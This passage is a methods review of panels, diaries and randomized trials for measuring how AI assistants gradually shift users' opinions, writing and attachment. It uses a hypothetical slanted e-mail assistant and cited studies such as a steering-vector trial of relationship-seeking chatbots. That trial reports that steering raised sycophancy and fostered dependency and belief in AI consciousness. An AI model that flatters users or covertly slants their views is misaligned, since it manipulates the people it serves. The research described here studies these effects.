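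The participants who remained were also somewhat less educated, with average education on a six-point scale falling from 4.37 to 4.15. That 0.16 SD drop is larger than the 0.1 SD shift in attitudes in the running example. Researchers who compare the averages of all participants in the first and sixth waves could therefore mistake a change in who took part for drift. They should compare each person's later answers with their own earlier ones, and check whether those who left had different starting attitudes.

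The dates illustrate the problem of background trends. The second wave opened on 6 November 2024, the day after the US presidential election. If the survey had included questions about policies, any change in the answers since September would have combined the effects of two months of AI use with those of the end of the campaign and its result.

The second panel is larger and more representative. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12,224 US residents in two waves over one year. They belonged to a probability-based panel, for which researchers select people by chance from the population instead of accepting volunteers. Men, younger adults, people with more education or income, and Democratic-leaning respondents were among those more likely to use language models. Many of these gaps seemed to widen during the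 year.

The study tracked awareness, use and perceptions of language models, so its reported results do not show whether policy views or writing drifted. It treats political leaning as a characteristic that helps explain who uses AI, not as an outcome that AI might change. For drift research, it is mainly useful for showing which differences between users and non-users a study has to measure. These gaps are not shrinking, so researchers can't expect them to disappear as AI becomes more common. Two waves would also be too few to fit the random-intercept model or to check whether the groups' views were already moving apart.

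### The effect of being surveyed repeatedly

Besides making people think more about traffic charges, repeated surveys may prompt them to read about the subject or try to give the same answer each time. Participants also learn how the questionnaire works. In the fifth wave of the IWM panel, people who said they used AI received many follow-up questions. In surveys like this, some participants may learn to deny use to finish sooner.

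The six-wave panel shows possible signs of such effects. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, and its highest value is 1. Between the first and sixth waves, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for general attitudes to AI and from 0.85 to 0.91 for attitudes to using it. Repeated questions may have led people to form more consistent opinions, or careless participants may have dropped out. But alpha for a scale on AI's risks and opportunities fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

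Knowledge tests are especially vulnerable because participants can look up the answers between waves. Every wave of the panel included the same 18 true-or-false statements about AI, so a higher score in the sixth wave would not necessarily mean that using AI had taught participants anything. The fifth questionnaire also told participants that the study was about how their use and attitudes "evolve over time", which might encourage them to look for changes in themselves. To reduce this risk, researchers studying the e-mail assistant could mix questions about the traffic charge with questions about other city policies and describe the study as a survey of work and public affairs.

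Comparing changes between users and non-users removes the effect of repeated surveys only if that effect is the same in both groups, and it may not be. Questions about traffic charges could make users notice the assistant's slant and resist it, which can't happen to non-users. A better check is to divide the recruits at random and survey one half in every wave and the other half only in the first and last. If users surveyed in every wave end 2 points lower than users surveyed only twice, and similar numbers from each half stayed in the study, the extra surveys probably caused the difference.

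Adding new participants in later waves is another common check, though newcomers may differ from people who stayed for a year. IWM's panel allows a weak version of this comparison. After the third wave, IWM re-invited people from the first wave who had missed a later one. They had answered fewer surveys than the regular participants, but they had also chosen to skip some, so either could explain a difference between the groups.

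### Panels made of text

Researchers can also build a panel from texts that people have already written. This avoids survey effects and lets them look back to the years before ChatGPT. A text panel follows the same authors over time, unlike large collections that mix different authors.

In *Writing in Symbiosis* (NeurIPS 2025), Doshi and Li studied 2,100 people who had posted on the chat service Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared how well two language models predicted each text. One was a version of GPT-2 trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was the newer Llama 3. They treated text as more AI-like if the newer model predicted it well but the older one predicted it poorly.

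A clustering program grouped authors with similar changes. One group, with 18 percent of the authors, moved towards AI style, and another, with 21 percent, moved away from it. A third group, with 41 percent, changed moderately in style and wrote more about AI. The remaining 20 percent fitted none of these groups. If the movements towards and away from AI style are both real, an average over all authors would hide much of the change.

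In the Discord messages, the average AI-likeness measure was up 23 percent in early 2023 and later fell 18 percent below its peak, leaving it about 1 percent above its starting point (1.23 × 0.82 ≈ 1.01). A study with one wave in 2022 and another in 2024 could have missed both changes. Doshi and Li suggest that writers began to avoid phrases that readers associated with AI.

However, the measure could have produced the same curve without any change in style. Doshi and Li trained the older model on text from their own collection, which may have included some of the writers' early messages. Those messages would then be easier for that model than anything written later. The newer model's training data ends in March 2023, so it includes names and events from early 2023 that the older model's data lacks, but neither model's data includes those from 2024. This could make the measure rise and then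 fall. Doshi and Li adjusted for topic, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Chance may also explain part of the division into groups. Authors needed only ten posts in each period to be included, so a few unusual messages could make someone appear to move in either direction. The clusters were fairly stable when the researchers shifted the dividing date, but that check reuses many of the same messages. Comparing 2021 with early 2022 would be more informative, because if a similar share of authors seemed to move towards AI style before ChatGPT existed, most of the later movement would be noise.

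Doshi and Li also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each author before and after November 2022. This removes stable differences between authors but not the effects of other events after that date. They could not observe who used AI, so they had no comparison group of known non-users, and they describe the study as non-causal.

A text panel without information about AI use has the same problem as the large collections. Its average style can shift because more texts are assisted, even if nobody's unassisted writing changes. Removing every message that looks AI-assisted would avoid this, but it would also remove messages by people who have learned to write that way themselves, which is the change the study is looking for.

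Detectors also make mistakes. Doshi and Li report a detector that caught 79 percent of AI texts and was right about 83 percent of those it flagged. How often a flag is right depends on how common AI text is. If half of the texts in their test came from AI, then in a collection with only 10 percent AI text, almost two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be wrong. *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* criticizes earlier studies for relying on commercial detectors whose workings are hidden. Even a perfect detector could not show whether an assistant had changed how someone writes without it. Researchers could find out more by asking some of the writers for their usage logs and for new texts written under supervision.

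### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use an assistant, and researchers can compare the people it affects with others. This comparison gives stronger evidence than an ordinary panel if the event is unrelated to people's views. For example, a company might introduce the e-mail assistant in one office months before another because of a technical delay. Researchers would compare all workers in the two offices, including those who ignored the assistant, because comparing only those who chose to use it would bring back self-selection.

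If access raises the share of users by 30 percentage points and average support for the traffic charge by 0.75 points, the estimated effect on those who use the assistant because they have access is 0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5 points. This calculation assumes that access affects attitudes only through a person's own use. That assumption would fail if non-users changed their minds after reading memos their colleagues wrote with the assistant.

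The release of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its devices, offered a possible natural experiment. IWM chose an American sample partly because the release was due in the US in autumn 2024, and its first survey asked whether people used Apple devices. Researchers could compare later changes in people who used Apple devices with changes in people who didn't. But Apple users may differ from other people in income and interests, and some may lack access to the new features or have no interest in them.

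An outage of the e-mail assistant can serve as an unplanned test of how people write without it. If the outage lasts a day, researchers can compare heavy users' messages with non-users' messages from that day, and with both groups' messages from before the launch. People may postpone difficult e-mails or switch to another chatbot, so researchers should compare similar messages and check whether people used other tools. An outage this short is also unable to show whether attitudes return to their earlier level.

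Bans can last longer. Action by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in April 2023. But if attitudes stay the same during a ban, the assistant may never have changed them, or it may have changed them in a way that lasts through a month without it. Only measurements from before people started using the assistant can distinguish the two.

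## Diary studies: recording use and its effects day by day

A panel that surveys people every two months misses most of what happens between surveys. In a diary study, people record, daily or several times a day, what they did with an assistant and what they thought or felt. Most diaries last days or weeks, which is long enough to learn how people use an assistant but usually too short to detect a slow change in their views.

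### Forms of diary

In the simplest diary studies, participants write one entry a day. In *Not heard or remembered*, a study of people's experiences of being overlooked, participants received a five-minute survey every evening for ten days and completed an average of 9.18 of the ten surveys. But in an evening entry, people have to recall the whole day, and few will remember a suggestion they read for two seconds that morning.

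Experience sampling relies less on memory. People receive phone prompts at random times, often five or six times a day, and report what they are doing or feeling at that moment. However, *Restoration in Its Natural Context* notes that random prompts are likely to miss rare events. If an office worker sees a suggestion about the traffic charge twice a week, few prompts will arrive soon after a suggestion.

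To study rare events, researchers can ask people for an entry each time they use an assistant. For four days, participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) answered nine short questions each time they used a language model. Software can also trigger the entries. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asked them again when they opened an e-mail that seemed related to it. Over two weeks, the study recorded 182 conversations from eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 of those 71 cases and fell in 32 of the 40.

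The evidence for this fall in trust is weaker than the counts suggest. A test that treated the 40 changes as independent would give a p-value far below the reported 0.045, so the reported test seems to use one value per person. That is the right approach, but it leaves at most eight data points. Trust was also the only one of five ratings with a significant result.

In the fourth form, people donate their chat logs and add notes on why they sent a message or how they reacted to the answer. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,174 such notes from 1,058 people, who wrote them during two new chat tasks of up to ten minutes each. Leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversations, so researchers can't rely on a model to work out what people were thinking in old chats. Notes written months later can't replace notes written during the chat,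 because an assistant can change how people remember their earlier views.

### Who donates a chat history

A donated chat history can cover months of use without daily effort from the participant. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who had obtained their data through the European legal right of access. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample excluded new and occasional users.

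Many people are unwilling to donate. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 ChatGPT users (27 percent) finished and donated their history. Those who donate can also differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer and confided in them more, and less likely if they used them intensively or had higher well-being. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, but errors in that model would make the correction less accurate.

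In *AI-Wrapped*, a workshop paper at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) offered people who donated their chat histories a personal report on their AI use. Eighty-two US adults uploaded their 2025 ChatGPT or Claude histories, 48,495 conversations in total. They could delete anything before uploading, and the researchers kept only the resulting analysis. Some participants still worried that others would judge them.

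A language model flagged 73.2 percent of these people for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions and work. But the program listed three warning signs for every participant, so no report could be free of them. It also summarized each person's whole year at once, which hides any change within the year. A study of slow changes would need a separate summary for each month.

### What people recorded

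*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a study in which frequent users of language models in South Korea were asked to work without them for four days and write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. The analysis covered ten people, six of them students. Working without the models was uncomfortable, and some participants postponed tasks or accepted lower standards. One stopped perfecting English e-mails to a professor. Several felt the work was more their own, and all said using language models had impeded their skills.

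These findings matter for tests of unassisted writing, because a rougher e-mail on the second day without an assistant may reflect less effort rather than lost skill. The study had no earlier unassisted texts and no comparison group, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Rewarding participants for quality in the unassisted test would make low effort a less likely explanation.

The same person may also use an assistant differently for different texts. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Rambler in the Wild*, 2025) gave 12 writers a dictation tool with AI editing for up to ten days. Each writer completed three pieces of at least 500 words and answered a survey every two days. For academic texts or texts with outside readers, the writers tended to dictate an outline and have the model expand it. One participant dictated five key points for a letter, and the model expanded each from one sentence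 to about five. For personal writing, they more often spoke at length and then reorganized the result. So if a worker starts writing more reports and fewer personal notes, the share of AI text could rise even if they write each kind the same way as before.

In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) had 24 university students in South Korea keep a journal for ten days with a language model that suggested sentences. The students wrote 215 entries and requested suggestions 932 times, using a suggestion in 434 of those cases. Some found that the model's emotional wording replaced their own. "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said," one participant said. For this reason, participants in a drift study should not write their diaries with the assistant. Kim and colleagues did not measure moods separately or collect journals from a control group, so these accounts don't show how much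 anyone's feelings changed.

Students who requested more next-sentence suggestions wrote longer entries (r = 0.58), but the number of suggestions they accepted was not significantly related to length. Reading suggestions may have prompted more writing, or students with more to write may have asked for more suggestions.

### A diary inside a randomized study

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) combined a diary with random assignment of 80 people to learn about nutrition using either ChatGPT or Google Search without its AI summaries. On each of eight weekdays, participants spent at least 10 minutes learning and about 20 minutes writing a diary entry. In the final knowledge test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points and the Google group 12.86. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided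 test would give about 0.14.

Attrition is a bigger problem. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Some people left because of the diary's written reflections and screenshots, and the researchers removed others for repeatedly poor entries.

The diary entries suggested why the groups might learn differently. Google users described checking information against another source in 27 of 140 entries, compared with 3 of 98 for ChatGPT users. On a test question about reading a nutrition label, 95 percent of the Google group and 57 percent of the ChatGPT group answered correctly. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their entries on food labels about a lack of real examples. This explanation came from an exploratory look at individual questions, so a new trial would have to test it.

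### Length, wording, payment and missed entries

Longer diaries capture more events, but more entries go missing. In *Distress Tolerance as a Moderator of Affective Forecasting Effects*, students received up to six prompts a day for eight weeks and answered at least one on about 32 of the 56 days. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used a four-week diary, which is long for a diary of chatbot use, but had only eight participants. For the e-mail assistant, researchers could run one-week diaries at the beginning and end of the 26 weeks instead of asking for entries throughout.

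Answers about a short, recent period seem more reliable. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gave 315 US adults a motion sensor and five phone prompts a day for a week. Participants were randomly assigned to report their activity over either the past 5 minutes or the past 120. Over the week, the 120-minute reports drifted away from the sensor readings, but the 5-minute reports did not. A diary about the e-mail assistant could therefore ask about the last message instead of the whole morning, and researchers could compare the answers with the program's log.

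Wording can also suggest an answer. Oh and colleagues asked, "What emotions did you feel because you could not use the LLM?" This assumes that the missing tool caused an emotion. "How do you feel right now?" would avoid the assumption. Mittal and colleagues offered a sample paragraph with blanks, including one for something unsatisfying or challenging. The template helps people write complete entries, but it also makes the entries more alike, which would distort a study of writing style.

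Payment and quotas affect what people record. Oh and colleagues required at least five entries a day, and their ten participants produced exactly the minimum, 200 entries in four days. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often people wanted to use a language model. Paying for each day, as Mittal and colleagues did, gives people who miss an entry a reason to return. Paying for each entry about the assistant would be riskier, because people could earn more by using it more.

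People are especially likely to miss diary prompts when they are short of time. For office workers, those may be the days with the most e-mails and the most suggestions from the assistant. Researchers can check the assistant's log to see whether exposure was higher on days without entries. They should also let people skip an occasional day instead of pushing them to invent an entry from memory.

### Why a diary seldom detects slow drift

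In the running example, the assistant shifts attitudes to the traffic charge by 2.5 points in 26 weeks. If the shift is steady, a two-week diary covers only

2.5 × 2 / 26 ≈ 0.19 points.

On a scale from 0 to 100, an unsteady finger on the slider could move an answer further than that.

Collecting many entries does not solve the problem, because answers from the same person resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If n people each write k entries, their information about the average is worth about

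n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent entries. With 100 people, 14 entries each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,400 / 7.5, or about 187. Extending the diary to 28 days raises the figure only to 193, and no number of extra days can raise it above 200. Asking 200 people for seven entries each would also produce 1,400 entries, but they would be worth 350 independent ones.

If entries have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 187 independent entries has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Measuring each person's change removes the lasting differences between people but still leaves too much noise. If researchers fit a straight line to each person's 14 answers, the average change over two weeks has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than eight times the expected drift. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that one day's random variation is unrelated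 to the next day's.

The way people answer can also change during the diary. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe studies in which people reported stronger negative feelings at the start than later, with no apparent reason for the change. Attitudes to a traffic charge may not follow this pattern, but a false drop of one point would be five times as large as the expected drift. Stone and colleagues also cite evidence that answers can become less varied or more neutral with repetition. If tired participants increasingly choose the middle of the scale, their answers will converge, and researchers could mistake this for homogenization of their views.

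### What diaries do well

A diary is much better at detecting effects that come and go within a day. Suppose attitudes are 3 points more favourable on days when people see slanted suggestions, and each of the 100 people sees them on seven of the 14 days. Comparing each person's days with and without them gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the diary would probably detect the difference. It could also show whether the effect follows short completions, whole drafts or chats about the policy.

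People may see these suggestions because they are already writing about the traffic charge, so randomly switching the suggestions off on some days would give a fairer comparison.

Diaries can also show workarounds that a log misses. One person in the ChatGPT group of the nutrition study wrote that they planned to look for real food labels on Google, the tool assigned to the other group. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, some people used chatbots on their phones, where the browser extension could not record that use.

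Finally, a small diary study can help researchers decide what to measure in a larger trial. Based on the journaling study, a trial could compare the emotions people report before and after they see the model's suggestions, and based on the dictation study, it could record the purpose of each text. If a dozen workers using the e-mail assistant reported that they mostly accept suggestions when they are in a hurry, researchers would have a reason to record time pressure in the trial.

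### When the diary changes the user

Writing about an assistant every day can change how people use it, an effect called reactivity. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues reported becoming more aware of using AI. Another noticed the chatbot's tendency to flatter and became more critical of its feedback. Like repeated surveys, a diary could therefore make workers notice the e-mail assistant's slant and resist it.

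The most direct way to test whether keeping a diary changes the assistant's effect is to assign the diary at random. Half the users of the slanted assistant and half the users of a neutral one would keep a diary, and everyone would take the same unassisted test at the end. Suppose the slanted assistant shifts attitudes by 2.5 points more than the neutral one among people without a diary, but by only 1 point more among people with one. The diary would then have reduced the slanted assistant's effect by 1.5 points. Logs from all four groups could show whether people with diaries also accepted fewer suggestions.

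Varying the number of prompts is a weaker test of whether prompts change people than including a group that receives none. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people became clearer about their emotions over time regardless of how often they were prompted. A few prompts may have been enough to cause the change, or something else may have caused it. Distinguishing these explanations would require a group without prompts.

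A short test can also miss reactivity that takes time to develop. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, participants reported only positive or only negative emotions for a week, and the researchers did not detect reactivity in mood or depressive symptoms. They note that earlier studies that found reactivity lasted 14 days to six weeks. A one-week pilot would therefore be poor evidence that a month-long diary leaves people's use of an assistant unchanged.

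## Randomized long-term trials: assigning assistants and following people for weeks

In panels and most diaries, participants decide how much to use an assistant. A randomized long-term trial randomly assigns people to different assistants or levels of use and follows them for weeks or months. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured, such as how many people are about to take a job in the city centre. News also reaches every group, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the assigned assistant or level of use had an effect. Several trials of this kind have tested chatbots, but most measured loneliness or attachment rather than opinions or writing.

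### What researchers can assign

| Assigned by chance | Example with the e-mail assistant | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The assistant or no assistant | The whole effect of having an assistant |
| Model | Slanted or neutral suggestions | The effect of the slant |
| Strength of a trait | 55, 70 or 95 of every 100 suggestions on traffic favour the charge | How the effect changes as the slant grows |
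| Amount of use | Suggestions on one, three or five days a week | Whether more use causes more change |
| Encouragement | Training and reminders, or neither | The effect on people who use the assistant because of the encouragement |

Comparing two models is often easiest, because everyone has an assistant and participants don't have to know which model they're using. But researchers can't detect an effect this way if both models share it, such as making memos shorter and more alike. To find out whether assistants in general make writing more alike, they also need a group that works without one.

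Encouragement suits companies that can't deny the tool to anyone, but most people ignore it or would have used the tool anyway. If training raises the share of users from 40 to 60 percent, it changes whether only a fifth of the group uses the tool. A 2.5-point effect on those people would then appear as a 0.5-point difference between the groups.

### Why a group without an assistant is hard to keep

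People who agree to work without an assistant still have chatbots on their phones and AI features in their office programs. Abdulhai and colleagues banned the control group in their one-session essay experiment from using AI or the internet, told participants that they would check the essays for signs of AI, and refused to pay anyone they caught. Such a ban would be almost impossible to enforce over half a year of office work, and the threat to withhold pay would give people a reason to hide their use. Researchers would learn more by paying everyone for honest answers about any other AI tools they used.

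Another option is to let the comparison group carry on as usual. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 people actively used conversational AI for five weeks, while 60 used AI and the internet as they normally did. Such a group is easy to maintain, but the comparison can only show the effect of using AI more than usual. The difference in AI use between the two groups also shrinks as AI spreads and people normally use it more.

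The choice of control group also determines what the result means. Ben Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise. Without the e-mail assistant, an office worker might write alone, copy an old memo or ask a colleague who favours the traffic charge, and the assistant's effect could be different compared with each of these.

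*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games as a control, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and answered the first before they knew which activity they would get. Because the control group also had a daily on-screen task involving language, the groups differed mainly in social contact with the chatbot.

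Overall, chatting with Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships, but a small effect is still possible. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between them had a chance error of roughly 0.15 SD, larger than the 0.1 SD shift in the running example.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano's published version adds that a desire for social connection predicted seeing the chatbot this way, while loneliness did not. But they did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people who saw it as humanlike may have differed in other ways. They also scored impact in two ways. One score kept the direction of the impact, and the other measured only its size, so on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, a person who chose 2 (harmful) and a person who chose 6 (helpful)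 both received a 2.

In a study of writing, a basic spelling and grammar checker is a better control than word games. It is closer to what people would otherwise use, and word games might improve their vocabulary. *Does using LLMs in daily life help or hinder learning* describes a six-month trial with this kind of control among people writing in a second language. The researchers randomly assigned participants to basic correction tools or to conversational tools such as ChatGPT. Each month, participants write an English essay and report how often and how they used the tools.

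The trial's published abstract covers only the first month, with six months of data promised for the following July. It reports that people used the tools in diverse ways, which might lead to varied results, but gives no estimate of an effect on their writing. It is also unclear from the abstract whether participants write the monthly essays without the tools. If they use the tools, the essays will show how assisted text changes over six months, but not whether the writers have changed.

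### A trial of five strengths of one trait

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people talk regularly to an AI that tries to build a relationship with them. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 UK adults whose mix of age, gender and race matched the census. For four weeks, participants talked for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday with a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta.

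The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest in the user. To control this, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. From about 16,000 examples of contrasting answers, the researchers learned a list v that made warm, relationship-seeking answers more likely. While the model was running, they changed its internal numbers h to

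h + λ·v.

The researchers used five values of λ: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and +1 (the most relationship-seeking). In a separate test, 297 people rated the versions, and relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ while the answers stayed coherent.

Written instructions can also give a model a trait, but users can undo them. In simulated conversations, users asked the AI to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool. Models given their personality through instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The unsteered model was also easy to change, so the main analysis compares the two positive values of λ with the two negative ones. In a trial of the e-mail assistant, researchers could check the logs every week to confirm that the slanted version was still slanted.

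Steering changed sycophancy as well as relationship-seeking. Sycophancy test scores rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = +1.5, so some of the effects on people may have come from the AI agreeing with them more. A slanted e-mail assistant could have the same problem if its suggestions for the charge were also better written than those against it.

Researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal subjects or UK policy, and to use an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The five strengths, two kinds of topic and two memory settings form 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Because each setting is balanced across the others, researchers can use everyone for each main comparison. For example, they could compare about 1,000 people assigned emotional topics with about 1,000 assigned policy topics.

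After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. A study that stopped after one session would have found a difference almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two at any stage.

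Other effects did not fade. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each Friday to rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. But most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than steadily growing attachment. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

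The researchers also classified each person by whether these feelings rose or fell. Over time, 23 percent liked the AI less but felt sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with the relationship-seeking versions than with the others. The final-week rise probably inflates the 23 percent. It distorts the comparison between versions less, because everyone faced the same ending, although the relationship-seeking versions may have made that ending harder.

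After a month of conversations, a relationship-seeking AI had no discernible psychosocial benefit. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out a difference as large as 0.1 SD. Because people in both groups talked to an AI, this result does not show that talking to one has no effect on emotional health.

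At the end of the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions rated AI systems in general as seeming 11 points more conscious than the other group did. Their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings was 4.9 points higher, although most participants still did not think so. The study did not require the AI to argue for its own consciousness, so a model's manner may be able to change beliefs without explicit persuasion.

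Many effects, including those on engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship, were strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at λ = 1. A trial that tested only the two extremes would have missed this peak. A slant could also have more influence when it is mild. People may absorb an assistant's mild preference for the traffic charge but reject suggestions that praise it in every memo, so testing only a strong slant could underestimate the influence of a weak one.

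The trial also collected data more directly relevant to political drift. In the policy conversations, participants chose from 25 topics and the AI argued for the proposal. The researchers recorded participants' support for the proposal before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations every week. The paper focuses on preferences, attachment and well-being, and leaves these influence tasks to a separate manuscript.

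### What one conversation leaves behind

A second group of 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session with the AI, and 87 percent of them returned about a month later for a final survey. In the group with daily conversations, 89 percent completed the month. By comparing the groups, Kirk and colleagues could examine which effects a single conversation produced and which appeared only after repeated use.

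People within each group were randomly assigned a version of the AI, so each group provides its own estimate of the effect of relationship-seeking. A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm version were 0.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than those who had talked to a cold one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a month of daily conversations, the difference was 4.9 points. The difference in wanting to seek AI companionship in future was 1.3 points in the single-conversation group and 5.8 points in the daily group.

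Finding one significant effect and one insignificant effect does not prove that the two differ. For future companionship, the two estimates differ by 4.5 points. The standard error of that difference, inferred from the reported figures, is about 2.4 points or slightly less, so the evidence that repetition mattered is borderline.

The groups also differed in how recently people had talked to the AI. The daily group answered the final questions right after its last conversation, while the single-exposure group answered after a month without one. A belief that appears only in the daily group could have built up over 20 conversations or come mostly from the latest one. A better design would randomly assign people to one conversation at the start, one at the end, or one every weekday, then survey everyone at the end and again a month later.

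Comparing the two groups' levels directly is weaker still, because participants were not randomly assigned to the groups, and Kirk and colleagues describe these comparisons as non-causal. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Odds are the number of people who said goodbye divided by the number who did not, so doubled odds do not mean that people were twice as likely to say goodbye. If the 44 percent refers to the daily group, the corresponding figure after one session is about 28 percent.

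The same problem affects a surprising result on well-being. People who had discussed policy for a month reported emotional health 0.09 SD better than the single-exposure group did. The two groups may have differed from the start in ways that adjusting for earlier scores did not capture. The reported confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred near 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

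### Nine chatbots and no group without one

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine conditions. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

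The first version, which Fang and colleagues released in March 2025, reported differences between the conditions. For example, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although this advantage shrank among heavy users. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. Its main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

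That finding does not show that heavy use caused harm. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, or a bad month may increase both loneliness and use. Random assignment does not rule out these explanations, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and not the amount of use. The early claim about voice had the same weakness wherever it depended on heavy use, since people decided how much to talk after learning which chatbot they had. To test the effect of the amount of use, researchers could have randomly assigned people to 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day.

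The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine versions had raised loneliness slightly and by the same amount, comparing them would not have revealed the increase.

Testing many conditions and outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Suppose a trial compares each of two voices with text, and each of two conversation types with open-ended conversation. With four outcomes, those four comparisons require 16 tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had an effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56 percent. Kirk and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their main comparisons in advance and correcting for the number of tests in each family of outcomes.

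### Why taking an assistant away may not undo its effect

An experiment on the social network X shows why researchers should not assume that an effect ends when its cause is removed. In summer 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added other posts and changed the order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one.

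Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Those who were switched gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, for instance, and 40.9 percent of them held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect. Their opinion index rose by 0.02 SD, with a standard error of about 0.02, whereas a reversal of the first effect would have lowered it by about 0.12 SD.

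The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Their posts would still appear if these users switched back to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that both groups would have seen after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher for people who had been switched to the algorithm.

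This explanation is plausible but not certain, because users had chosen their original feeds. People who had deliberately picked the chronological feed might react to an algorithm differently than people who had kept the default. The result still held when the researchers weighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not match the groups on traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

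An assistant could leave similar traces. A worker who uses the slanted e-mail assistant for 26 weeks may save its sentences as templates or subscribe to a newsletter it recommended. The worker would then keep seeing arguments for the traffic charge after the company switched to a neutral assistant. As with Italy's ban on ChatGPT, removing the assistant might then change nothing, even if using it had shifted opinions.

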